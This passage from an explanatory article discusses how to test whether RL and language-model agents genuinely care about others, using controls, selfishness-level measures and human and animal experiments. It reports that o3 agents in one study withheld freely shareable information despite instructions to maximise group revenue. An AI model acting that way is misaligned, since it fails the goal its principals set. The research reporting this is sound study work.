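Tong and colleagues also retested Empathic DQN, the method that Bussmann and colleagues tested on the robot and the cat. It did quite well at rescuing the human when the vat was on the shortest path and in the C-shaped layout, but poorly in the two layouts that required a detour. Its success on the shortest path doesn't show concern for the human, because the plain DQN succeeded there too. The C-shaped layout is better evidence, since the plain DQN rescued almost nobody there. Empathic DQN therefore seems to have had some concern for the human, but not enough to take a detour.

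Tong and colleagues conclude that the agent's capacity for empathy is too weak. The agent may have given the human too little weight, or it may have underestimated how much the human would gain. A lower selfishness parameter might have been enough to produce the detours.

They also consider their own environment too simple. The human never moves, and each step subtracts only a hundredth of the goal's value from the reward. The agent with the full reward reached the goal in all six layouts, so the experiment shows that it will accept a short delay to save someone, but not whether it would give up the goal.

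### Tests where helping is free

Tests where an agent gives up nothing by helping (C = 0) are an unreliable way to compare the two agents. Any agent with a positive w should help in these tests, but a self-interested agent does equally well whether it helps or not, so its behaviour depends on habits from training or on how it breaks ties. A gap between the two agents could therefore appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to concern for others.

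*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) studied this case with language models. Ten copies of the same model each had to complete tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. Sending a piece was free, and the sender kept its own copy. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for every missing piece and answered every request completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Groups of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, and groups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79%.

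To find out whether o3 was unable or unwilling, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the maximum when the program answered all requests, but only 15% when the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them. So the problem was that o3 did not share. Self-interest alone does not explain this, because withholding information earned an agent nothing.

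In a further run, agents received $1,000 for each piece they shared, a tenth of the value of a task. This made C negative, and o3's output almost tripled, to about half the maximum. The bonus is a practical remedy, but it gives both selfish and considerate agents a reason to share, so an experimenter couldn't use this version to tell them apart.

A test can also exaggerate an agent's preference if the agent gives up nothing by acting on it. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, asked language models to divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another, where the groups had arbitrary names such as "Blue" and "Gold". When the models could not keep any points themselves, twelve of them strongly favoured their own group, by a median of about 6 points. When they could keep points, the median fell to about 2.

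The free version also made the effect of past sharing harder to see. In another condition, the models first saw ten rounds in which agents shared points. This history increased GPT-4.1 mini's favouritism by 0.4 points in the free version and 3.8 in the costly one. Chen explains that in the free version, the group name alone had already pushed favouritism close to its maximum, leaving little room for history to increase it.

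### Measuring the conflict in a whole game

The key example gives C and B. They are much harder to work out in a game with several agents and thousands of steps, but two measures from game theory show how much concern for others a game requires.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, change each player's payoff to

own payoff + α × total payoff of all players

The *selfishness level* of a game is defined by adding α times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. It is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total is an equilibrium. Because the total includes the player's own payoff, that payoff counts 1 + α and everyone else's counts α. The weight on another player's payoff relative to one's own is therefore w = α/(1 + α).

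Take a prisoner's dilemma with n players, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives b to each of the others. By cooperating, a player changes its own payoff by −c and the total by b(n − 1) − c. The selfishness level is therefore c/(b(n − 1) − c). In terms of the caring weight, this is

w = c/(b(n − 1))

which is the threshold C/B again, since b(n − 1) is what the others gain together. If c = 1 and b = 2, two players need a w of 0.5, but eleven players need only 0.05, because each act of cooperation benefits ten others.

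Adding players can also make cooperation harder. Suppose players pay into a fund that is doubled and divided equally. In a group of four, a player who pays in 1 gets back 0.5, losing 0.5, while the others gain 1.5 in total, so the threshold for w is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. In a group of 100, the player loses 0.98 and the others gain 1.98 in total, so the threshold rises to 0.98/1.98, or about 0.49. An agent with w = 0.4 should contribute in the small group but not in the large one, and an experimenter who tested only the large group would wrongly conclude that it was selfish.

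For some games the selfishness level is infinite. In Apt and Schäfer's version of the tragedy of the commons, each player takes a share of a common resource and receives

own share × (1 − total taken)

The total payoff is highest, at 0.25, when the players together take half. If two players each take a quarter, a player who then takes a tiny amount ε more gains ε/4 − ε², while the total falls by only ε². The ratio of the gain to the loss grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no finite α completely removes the temptation to take more.

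Concern for others helps in this game even at weights below w = 1, the value that corresponds to an infinite α. Two selfish players would each take a third and get 0.222 together. If both have w = 0.5, each takes 2/7 and they get 0.245 together, which recovers 82% of what they lost by being selfish. The game is a good test as long as the experimenter measures how much the agents take, and not only whether they reach the optimum.

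Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, approach the question from the other side. Each player keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level* is the highest s at which cooperating is the best choice for every player, whatever the others do. With n players,

w = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s)

In a two-player prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, the measures are different ways of writing the same threshold.

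| Measure | Threshold | Caring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Selfishness level (α) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Self-interest level (s) | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Selfishness parameter (β) | 3/4 | 1/3 |

The measures can give different results in other games. In a stag hunt, hunting together is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. Willis and colleagues require hunting to be the better choice even if the partner doesn't hunt, which gives a self-interest level of 2/3, or w = 0.5, in their version of the game. The selfishness level gives the concern for others at which agents could cooperate, while the self-interest level gives the concern at which they would cooperate without having to trust one another.

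Neither measure can be calculated directly for most gridworlds, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates the self-interest level by training agents. It starts with PPO agents that have learned to be selfish, lowers s in stages and finds the highest value at which the group performs about as well as its best. With seven agents and five seeds, the estimate was between 0.29 and 0.33 for a version of Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for a version of Cleanup.

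The thresholds convert to caring weights of roughly 0.33 to 0.4 for Harvest and 0.4 to 0.5 for Cleanup. An agent with w = 0.1 might therefore behave much like the baseline in either game, even if its design worked as intended. The thresholds are deliberately strict, because the agents had to unlearn selfish habits. Agents that had only played alone also learned to cooperate at slightly lower weights, though more slowly.

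In Externality Mushrooms, another game from the same experiments, self-interest and the group's interest turned out to favour the same choice. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater 1 point, or green ones, which give 2 points divided among everyone, so the eater gets 0.4. Each mushroom eaten makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms therefore receives a share later when others eat the new ones, and over time it earns more than it would from red ones. C is negative, and giving the agents a stake in one another's rewards did not improve the group's result.

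When the selfish agents trained in the full group from the start, they ate almost nothing but red mushrooms, which was bad for everyone, including themselves. They learned the better strategy only when the researchers began with one agent and added the others gradually. An experimenter who used the badly trained agents as a baseline would have seen a typical social dilemma and might have credited a considerate design with solving it.

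To check for this, the researchers put trained cooperators and trained defectors in groups of varying composition and recorded each agent's reward. The difference between a defector's reward and a cooperator's, with the same companions, is a direct estimate of C. Defecting always earned an agent more reward in Harvest, while cooperating usually earned it more in the mushroom game.

### The objection that conflict cases are rigged

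One could object that researchers choose conflict cases in which the baseline is bound to fail. A selfish agent will not make a detour for someone in a vat, since its reward gives it no reason to, and we hardly need an experiment to predict this.

A test has to separate the possible motives, and ordinary situations often don't. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) study this problem for an observer who sees only what agents do. They assume that each agent maximises its own reward plus a weight times the average reward of the others. They prove that watching one group is not enough to determine what each agent wants for itself, even if the observer already knows how altruistic everyone is. Watching each agent in at least two groups can be enough if its companions behave differently enough, and the observer can then also work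 out how altruistic the agents are. In the best case, one extra agent and three different groups are sufficient.

In the vat experiment, the different layouts serve the same purpose as the different groups. An agent that smashes a vat on the shortest path might want to reach the goal, free the human or just smash vats. Tests with an empty vat and a vat to the side rule out two of these explanations for each agent. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes choosing environments in its method for inferring a reward, and cites earlier work that looked for edge cases in which a designer's stated reward fails.

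The test must also show that the considerate agent succeeds where the baseline fails. This isn't guaranteed, since Empathic DQN failed when the human was further away. A fair set of tests also includes cases where the considerate agent should not help, either because C is greater than wB or because nobody needs help. Tong and colleagues needed the empty vats to distinguish an agent that rescues people from one that smashes everything.

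The objection does weaken claims about how useful a design would be. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 errands. In 900 of them nobody else is affected, in 80 helping also benefits the robot, in 15 helping leaves the robot worse off by less than wB, and in 5 it leaves the robot worse off by more than wB. The selfish robot and the considerate one act differently in 15 errands, or 1.5%. A test containing only cases like those 15 would show a difference of 100 percentage points.

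To estimate the benefit in use, researchers would need to know how often such cases occur, how much is at stake in each, and whether the concern for others makes the robot slower or clumsier in the remaining 985 errands. A hospital robot that shares narrow corridors with patients may face a conflict every few minutes, while a warehouse robot with its own aisles may almost never face one, even if both do equally well on the same test.

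## Other explanations for a difference, and the controls that rule them out

Suppose several agents share an orchard, and one with w = 1 picks fewer apples than one with w = 0, although picking less lowers its own score. It is tempting to say that the agent holds back for the sake of the others. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The treatment behaves better towards others than the baseline does.
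2. The two agents differ only in the caring weight.
3. Nothing else that the caring weight changes explains the behaviour.

If all three are true, the treatment agent behaves better because it responds to the others' interests, which means it would act differently if those interests were different.

Measurement can establish the first premise, and a matched baseline establishes the second, but the third is much harder to establish. Changing w takes one line of code, but it affects the size, timing and variability of the rewards, which in turn affect how fast the agent learns and how active it is. Any of these effects might cause the agent to leave apples on the trees.

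### A reward of a different size

At w = 1, an agent may learn from rewards about twice as large as the baseline's. The size of the rewards alone does not change which policy is best, but it can change which policy the agent finds in the time available. For example, training programs usually limit how far the network can change in one update, and this limit has a different effect when the rewards are larger.

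The *self-scaling control* tests for this using an agent that has its own reward rescaled as in the treatment but receives no information about others. If it behaves as well as the treated agent, the good behaviour doesn't depend on that information. Mohamed and colleagues included such a control in their October 2026 experiments, and its results undermined an apparent success.

They wanted to know whether agents can learn to cooperate without seeing one another's rewards. All their agents were independent PPO learners, in three groups:

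- *Plain PPO* agents had no social term and served as the self-interested baseline.
- *True-reward* agents had a social term based on the others' actual rewards.
- *Self-referenced* agents had to estimate the others' rewards by applying a model of their own reward to what they saw the others do.

The social term came in three versions. Benevolent agents valued the average outcome of the others. Inequity-averse agents lost reward for being ahead of or behind the others. Angle-based agents used the angle from social psychology described earlier to weigh their own outcome against the others'.

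Self-referenced agents could use their estimates either in the reward or in the policy update, where the estimates change how strongly the agent reinforces each action without changing its reward. Benevolence generally worked better in the policy update. Inequity aversion worked only in the reward, together with a "look-ahead" that credits each agent with what it is about to earn. The results below use these combinations, tuned on three seeds and then trained afresh on eight others.

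### Escape Room

In Escape Room, five agents choose at each step between pulling a lever, standing at a door and staying put. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and everyone standing there earns 10. The best possible total is therefore 2 × 10 − 3 = 17.

The plain PPO agents did not learn to open the door and ended with a total of −0.3. The benevolent agents reached 17.0 with true rewards and 15.7 with estimated ones. The inequity-averse agents reached 17.0 in both cases.

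The game's design rules out rescaling as an explanation for these results, so no control agent is needed. Pulling the lever gives points only to someone else, and a loss of 1 point is still a loss when multiplied by any positive number.

Success depended on the details of the method. Mohamed and colleagues tried 16 self-referenced versions in groups of two to twelve. At least one reached the optimum at every group size, but in groups of five or more, only two or three of the 16 came within 10% of it.

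In the groups that escaped, the same three agents lost reward by operating the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated past returns, which reduced the value of an agent's own gains if it had been ahead. With the ledger, the inequity-averse agents shared the task of operating the lever on all eight seeds. The lowest return of any agent rose from −1 to 1.27 per episode, and the group's total return fell to 13.1.

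The lower total came from a coordination problem rather than poor estimates. When Mohamed and colleagues gave benevolent agents one shared ledger of true returns, the agents' total hardly changed (13.49 compared with 13.52). Each agent pulled the lever in the opening step with a probability of about 0.35, apparently without regard to what the others were doing. If they acted independently, the chance that exactly three of five would pull is 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 0.18, which matches how often it happened.

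### Clean Up and Nash welfare

The total doesn't show who receives it, so Mohamed and colleagues also report *Nash welfare*, a kind of average that falls when returns are unequal. For N agents with average returns R₁ to R_N, it is

((1 + R₁) × (1 + R₂) × … × (1 + R_N))^(1/N) − 1

where negative returns count as 0. (In Escape Room, they first add 5 to every return.) If two agents earn 50 each, their Nash welfare is 50. If they earn 90 and 10, it is 30.6, and if they earn 100 and 0, it is 9.0, although the total is 100 each time.

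The next table gives the results for five agents in Clean Up, their version of the Cleanup game. All figures are per episode.

| Agents | Total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |

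The benevolent agents with true rewards collected the most apples, but they split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards shared both the work and the apples, so their Nash welfare is almost the same as their average return.

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that true rewards can mislead an inequity-averse agent. An agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. The look-ahead corrects this impression. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

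### A control that ignores everyone else

Commons Harvest is their version of the orchard game, with seven agents. Each agent can fire a beam that takes 50 points from the agent it hits, and the agent that fires loses 1 point. The last column shows the average step, out of 1,000, at which the agents ate their apples. A higher number means they left more apples for later.

| Agents | Total | Nash welfare | Poorest agent | Average step |
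|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 46 |
| Self-scaling control | 302 | 42.0 | 31.2 | 108 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 195 |
| Angle-based, true rewards | 744 | 26.5 | 3.2 | 349 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | −1,935 | 0.2 | −771 | 88 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 | 195 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 271 | 15.2 | 0.3 | 77 |

The self-scaling control uses no information about the other agents, yet it has the highest Nash welfare, and its poorest agent does better than the poorest agent under any other method. Without this control, we might have taken the benevolent agents' score of 35.9, compared with 30.1 for plain PPO, as a sign that concern for others had made the group better off.

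Selfish agents can have high Nash welfare here because their earnings, though low, are roughly equal. The plain PPO agents stripped the orchard early and collected about 30 apples each, so inequality barely lowered their score. The control agents also earned similar amounts, but collected about 43 apples each. Under true-reward benevolence, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, and Nash welfare fell sharply.

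The control is an angle-based agent with the angle set to 0°. If its extra term sits in the reward, the agent receives

own reward + α × running total of its own recent rewards

where the running total fades with time. Each apple then keeps paying out in smaller and smaller amounts after the agent has eaten it. Over a long episode, this multiplies the value of every apple by the same factor, so the best policy hardly changes. Any improvement must then come from how the agent learns. The extra term changes the timing of the reward as well as its size, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

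The angle-based agents with true rewards are the closest match for this control. They collected 533 more apples than plain PPO, and the control collected 91 more, so about a sixth of their gain could arise without any information about others. The control doesn't explain the rest of the gain or their much greater patience. Mohamed and colleagues don't treat welfare in this game as evidence of cooperation. They report the control's results on new seeds only for Commons Harvest, so we can't make the same check in Clean Up.

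### A better-timed signal

An agent that strips a patch of apples harms itself too, but only much later. Working out which earlier action caused a later reward, called *credit assignment*, is one of the hardest parts of reinforcement learning. A penalty for getting ahead of the others arrives almost as soon as the agent overpicks, so the agent might learn from it what was already in its own long-term interest.

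Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tested how much timing matters. Their agents played Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five. The baseline was A3C, a close relative of A2C. The treatment subtracted two penalties from each agent's reward, one for being ahead of the others and one for being behind.

In Cleanup, the penalty for being ahead led to a much larger total than the baseline's, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked better. Even a single agent with this penalty could protect the orchard by firing its beam at agents that took too much.

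Hughes and colleagues then delayed the same penalties, and the benefit disappeared in both games. They conclude that inequity aversion works as an "early warning system" for harm that would otherwise show up too late for agents to learn from.

They also explain why an immediate penalty can change which choice is better for an agent. Suppose that, in the short run, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 1, and half of a large group cooperates. The average is 2, so a defector is 1 point ahead. If the penalty is more than 2 for each point ahead, defecting is worth less than 1, and cooperating is immediately better. When few agents cooperate, a defector is barely ahead of the average, so the penalty has little effect. This fits their finding that the penalty for being ahead works only if enough of the group has it.

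The delay experiment shows that timing matters, but it doesn't show that concern for others is unnecessary. An agent that gave weight to others would also struggle to learn if it found out too late which of its actions had hurt them. A better control would give a selfish agent an equally prompt signal about its own future, such as an immediate penalty equal to the apples it will later lose by stripping a patch. If that agent spared as many apples as the agent in the treatment condition, better credit assignment would be enough to explain the result.

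Mohamed and colleagues found a similar sensitivity when their agents could see only part of the map. The inequity-averse agents that used estimates with a look-ahead earned nothing in Clean Up. Their estimated rewards still had a correlation of 0.98 or higher with the true rewards, so bad estimates were not the cause. Agents given the true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead, but earned 573 apples without it at their own best setting. The look-ahead misjudged positions that the agent had never seen from the other's viewpoint, so the agents were still averse to inequality but responded to gaps that didn't exist.

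### Doing less and learning less

When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents in Clean Up a strong penalty for being ahead, based on true rewards, the agents stopped eating altogether. This was an obvious failure in Clean Up, but in an orchard game the same passivity could be mistaken for restraint, because an agent that stands still leaves plenty of apples.

Slow learning can have the same effect. In a paper written for a 2022 conference and posted in July 2026, Wei and colleagues report that the egoistic agents' joint reward in Harvest rose quickly, peaked and then fell as they learned to pick apples faster than they could grow back. The treatment agents learned more slowly, and by the end of training their joint reward about matched the egoists' peak. These totals alone don't rule out that the treatment agents were at an earlier stage and would have declined later. Within an episode, however,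 the treatment agents collected apples at a steady rate to the end, while the egoists ran out. This suggests restraint, though all of these results come from a single seed.

The simplest check is to train the agents for longer. If good behaviour fades as an agent becomes more skilled, it probably came from poor learning. Mohamed and colleagues extended the training of some agents in Commons Harvest from 7 to 14 million steps. Their self-referenced agents mostly stayed at the level they had reached, and the benevolent agents with true rewards kept improving.

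An experimenter can test whether low activity explains the difference by making the selfish agent stand still on enough randomly chosen steps that it moves about as much as the treatment agent. If it then leaves as many apples as the treatment agent, concern for others has added nothing. The experimenter can also use a situation where helping requires action, such as freeing someone from a vat, because an agent that does nothing will not help.

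### A hidden benefit to the agent

An agent that cleans in Cleanup eats some of the apples that grow as a result. This benefit should attract the selfish baseline just as much, so it can explain a difference only if the treatment agent discovers it and the baseline doesn't. This can happen in the stag hunt, where caring about a partner may lead an agent to an outcome that is also better for itself.

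Wei and colleagues compared egoistic pairs with "utilitarian" pairs, which shared their rewards equally (w = 1). In the hard version of Cleanup, both kinds of pair ended with one cleaner and one free rider, but the details differed.

| Pair | Joint reward per step | Cleaning actions per step | Poorer agent's share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 0.12 | 0.18 | 17% |
| Utilitarian | 0.18 | 0.28 | 3% |
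| Treatment | 0.31 | 0.30 | 39% |

The utilitarian cleaner cleaned over 50% more than the egoistic one but got roughly a quarter of the apples. Its partner's reward can explain the extra cleaning in a way that its own apples can't.

The treatment pairs cleaned hardly more than the utilitarian pairs but collected far more, because both agents cleaned and each cleaning action produced more reward. In further runs, increasing the weight on the partner's reward led to more cleaning, while strengthening the preference for equal rewards divided the cleaning more evenly without changing the amount much. Comparing the treatment only with egoists would have hidden the difference between these two effects.

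Hughes and colleagues made a hidden benefit impossible in three small games. Two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button.

- In *Dictate apples*, one agent has all the apples and can send those it has not yet eaten to the other room.
- In *Give apples*, an agent with twice as many apples as its neighbour can add apples to the neighbour's room at no cost to its own supply.
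- In *Take apples*, the agent with fewer apples can destroy the ones its neighbour has left.

A selfish agent has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the A3C baseline behaved accordingly. Agents averse to being ahead pressed the button significantly more often in Dictate apples and Give apples, even though in Dictate apples this could only reduce their own reward. The neighbour was in a sealed room and couldn't reciprocate, so this is strong evidence against a hidden benefit to the agent.

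In Take apples, agents averse to having less than others pressed the button, which harmed their neighbour and gained them nothing. This suggests that the agents that protected the orchard in Harvest were responding to what others had, but not for the others' good. Their fines also wasted a large part of what the group collected.

### Kindness or confusion in people

Economists faced the same problem with human subjects. In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much of their money to put into a fund that benefits everyone. A selfish player who understands the game puts in nothing, but real players often start by contributing about half. They may be kind, or they may not have understood the rules. Since nobody can contribute less than nothing, any mistake by a selfish player looks like generosity. The same is true of a clumsy artificial agent in any task where the best selfish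 policy never helps others.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate the two. People played in groups of five that changed every round. Each round, each player had 60 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared fund. A kept token paid the player 1 cent, and a contributed token paid each of the five members half a cent. Andreoni assigned 40 people to each of three conditions. In the *regular* condition, they played this game. In the *rank* condition, they learned how their earnings ranked within the group and received money only for their rank, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. In an intermediate condition, they learned their rank but earned money as in the regular condition. The table gives the percentage of tokens that people contributed.

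| Condition | Round 1 | Round 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 56.0 | 26.5 | 44.1 |
| Regular pay, rank shown | 45.8 | 9.0 | 22.8 |
| Pay by rank | 32.7 | 5.4 | 12.6 |

Andreoni reasoned that anyone who still contributed when pay depended on rank was confused. Two conditions showed people their rank and differed only in how they were paid, so he took the difference in contributions between them as a measure of kindness. The remaining drop, caused by showing people their rank, could reflect either kindness or confusion. Counting the people who contributed anything, he attributed 43% of cooperation to kindness, 33% to confusion and 23% to one or the other. Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round and 14% in the last.

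Paying players by rank raises the caring weight w needed to make contributing worthwhile. In the regular game, contributing a token costs a player half a cent and gives the others 2 cents in total, so it is worthwhile when w is above 0.25. When pay depends on rank, the group's total pay is fixed, so the others gain exactly what the contributor loses, and contributing is worthwhile only when w is above 1. Someone with w = 0.5 should therefore contribute in the regular game and stop when pay depends on rank.

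### Partners who are computers or hidden from view

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, point out that Andreoni's design left about 38% of cooperation in the second half of the game unclassified. In their own experiment, 20 people played in groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computers. Those 32 knew that their partners were computers and that nothing they did would affect what the computers contributed.

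People contributed 52.8% of their tokens when playing with other people and 28.6% when playing with computers. If the contributions made when playing with computers measure confusion, then confusion accounts for 54% of the contributions made when playing with people. Over ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% in the computer groups and from 62% to 51% in the human groups. Houser and Kurzban conclude that growing understanding can explain the whole decline. They admit that some people may have given to the computers to save the experimenter money, to avoid looking greedy, or because they didn't believe the instructions.

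Burton-Chellew and West objected that people might want to help even a computer, so they hid the social side of the game. In their 2013 experiment, people put virtual coins into a "black box" that paid uncertain returns, without knowing that they were playing a public-goods game with one another. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, report that contributions in both the black box and the ordinary game began at 40–50% and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth round. People who did not know that anyone else was involved therefore looked about as cooperative as people who did.

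The speed of the decline depends on how easy it is to learn from one's earnings. In the 2022 study, with the other players now simulated, people in groups of three with a return of 0.4 per coin were putting in 4.7 of their 20 coins by the end. People in groups of twelve were still putting in 9.7 after 16 rounds, and 5.4 after 40. In a large group, a player's earnings depend much less on their own choice than on everyone else's. Selfish artificial agents in large groups may look generous for longer for the same reason.

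Burton-Chellew and West also describe games in which players get back more than one coin for each coin they contribute. Both selfish and kind players should then contribute everything, but many don't at first. In these games, players look mean when they make the same mistakes that would make them look generous in the ordinary game.

Camerer (2013), in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality*, argued that results from other experiments, other cultures and brain research show that people are prosocial, not merely mistaken. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated what 616 people learned about their own earnings from what they learned about others' choices, and reached the conclusion in their title. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*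 (2024), only 2.8% of participants reported not fully understanding the task, and excluding them did not change the results, but these self-reports may miss people who misunderstood the task without realizing it.

The human results show that a theoretical selfish player, who understands everything and never errs, is a poor baseline for a real player, though we can't infer from them how an artificial agent will behave. Training an actual selfish agent as the baseline avoids this problem only if that agent understands the task as well as the treatment agent does.

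### An empty place for the partner

In a prosocial choice task, an animal chooses between an option that feeds only itself and one that also feeds a partner. Animals can't answer questions about their motives, so researchers compare these choices with those in control trials, where there is no partner.

*Adult bonobos show no prosociality* (2022) cites an earlier experiment in which bonobos chose the generous option in about 79% of trials with a partner and about 84% of control trials. Training before the test had probably drawn them to that option. In the newer study, bonobos chose it about half the time, and no more often with a partner than without.

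A rate of 79% also appears in *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2018), where chimpanzees tested in mother-offspring pairs could choose to feed themselves, the other or both. They usually chose to feed both, which didn't require them to give up any food. When they could feed only one, they preferred to feed themselves.

Even a clear difference between trials with and without a partner doesn't establish the motive. *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2014) lists getting a favour in return, avoiding conflict and impressing a mate as possible reasons for helping. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* (2016) reports that capuchin monkeys pass objects to humans in exchange for food but not to other capuchins that need the objects to get food.

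### Four tests for artificial agents

The controls for people and animals suggest four tests for an agent that seems to help another. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why the agent helps | Other removed | Other's goal reversed | Trained on a stranger's reward | Cost of helping raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other's interests | stops | supports the new goal | helps no more than the baseline | stops when C exceeds wB |
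| Rescaled reward or poor learning | continues | continues as before | may continue | no clear stopping point |
| The act itself pays | continues | continues as before | may continue | stops when C exceeds its own gain |
| The other returns favours | stops | supports the new goal | may continue | stops when C exceeds the value of the favour |

**Removing the other** is one control, used in the empty vat and the bonobos' control trials. The experimenter should keep everything else in the scene the same, and the agent should also have trained in scenes without the other. Otherwise the agent may behave differently just because the scene is unfamiliar.

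**One control is to change the other agent's goal.** If the other agent wanted a door open and now wants it shut, an agent that responds to its interests should stop opening the door. Mohamed and colleagues tried a milder change in Clean Up by making apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents. An agent that leaves an apple for one of these two loses 1 point while its neighbour gains 2, so leaving the apple is worthwhile if the agent's weight on that neighbour is above 0.5. No type of agent clearly did this. The two agents ate about as many apples as the rest, even when the others received their true rewards. The agents had kept their settings from the original game, and their weights may have been too low. Still, the cooperation in Clean Up doesn't show that the agents considered how much others valued an apple.

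**Swapping in a stranger's reward.** During training, the experimenter replaces the other agent's reward in the social term with that of an agent in a separate copy of the game. The new reward is about as large and variable as the old one, but the agent can't influence it. As Mohamed and colleagues note, adding a term that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves the average policy update unchanged. A benevolent agent should therefore learn to behave like the selfish baseline, and if it still cooperates, the size or noise of the reward may be responsible. An inequity-averse agent can still reduce its penalty for being ahead of the stranger by earning less, so it may pick fewer apples for reasons unrelated to its neighbours.

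This test also helps identify an agent that cooperates only because it expects favours in return. Such an agent stops helping when the other leaves and adapts when the other's goal changes, just as a caring agent would. But the favours are part of its own reward, so it can still learn to help when the social term contains a stranger's reward.

**Varying the cost.** An agent that responds to another's interests should help while C is below wB and stop when it is above. An agent that helps by mistake has no reason to stop there. The experimenter can also make C negative, as in games where contributing benefits the contributor. Every competent agent should then help, so the rate of failure to help shows how often the agent makes mistakes. If the baseline fails in 30% of these cases and the treatment in 5%, the baseline has learned the task less well, which may also explain part of the difference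 between them in the conflict cases.

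## How large and how reliable the difference must be

A difference may be too small to matter, or may vanish when researchers retrain the agents, even when concern for others is the only remaining explanation for it. To judge its size or reliability, researchers must first decide what to measure, because an agent that gives weight to others changes several outcomes at once.

### Four outcomes to report

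A report on an other-regarding agent should give at least how much others gain, how much the agent loses, the group's total reward and the worst-off agent's share of that total. In the constructed example below, a robot works alongside three other agents. Its designers train it with five different caring weights and record everyone's reward per episode.

| w | Robot's own reward | Others' reward | Group total | Poorest agent's reward | Poorest agent's share |
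|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 4 | 6% |
| 0.25 | 49 | 30 | 79 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 46 | 38 | 84 | 11 | 13% |
| 1 | 40 | 46 | 86 | 6 | 7% |
| 4 | 28 | 50 | 78 | 5 | 6% |

The best weight depends on the measure. It is 0 for the robot's own reward, 4 for the others' reward, 1 for the group total and 0.5 for the poorest agent. A researcher who reported only one measure could recommend almost any of these robots. The choice of measure also mattered in the Clean Up experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, where the agents with the highest group total did not have the highest Nash welfare.

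Plotting the others' reward against the robot's own shows how much the others gain for each point the robot loses. Moving from w = 0 to w = 0.25 lowers the robot's reward by 1 point and raises the others' by 10. Over the next three steps, the robot loses 3, 6 and then 12 points, while the others gain 8, 8 and then 4. The last step is worthwhile only to someone who values a point for the others at more than three points for the robot. At w = 0.5, the others already get 60% of their largest gain in the table, while the robot takes 18% of its largest loss. Comparing only w = 0 with w = 4 would not show this.

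The curve is also a check on training. If the others follow fixed policies and the robot optimises perfectly, raising w can't lower the others' reward. A dip in their reward therefore suggests noise or poor learning. This check fails if the others are learning too, since they may take advantage of a more generous robot.

Research on safe robots has a similar practice. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must avoid hazards, report reward and safety violations separately. They include a PPO agent that ignores violations, to show roughly how much reward is available when safety doesn't count. They also vary the permitted number of violations, which produces a curve much like the one above.

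### A worked comparison with five runs each

Suppose researchers choose harm to others as their main outcome and train a baseline and a treatment five times each. The table gives the harms per episode for each trained agent.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (w = 0) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Treatment | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

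The treatment halved the average, from 0.8 to 0.4. A confidence interval shows how far this difference of 0.4 could be from the one that an unlimited number of runs would give. Welch's method suits this case because it doesn't assume that both agents vary equally. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend it for comparing learning algorithms. It has four steps:

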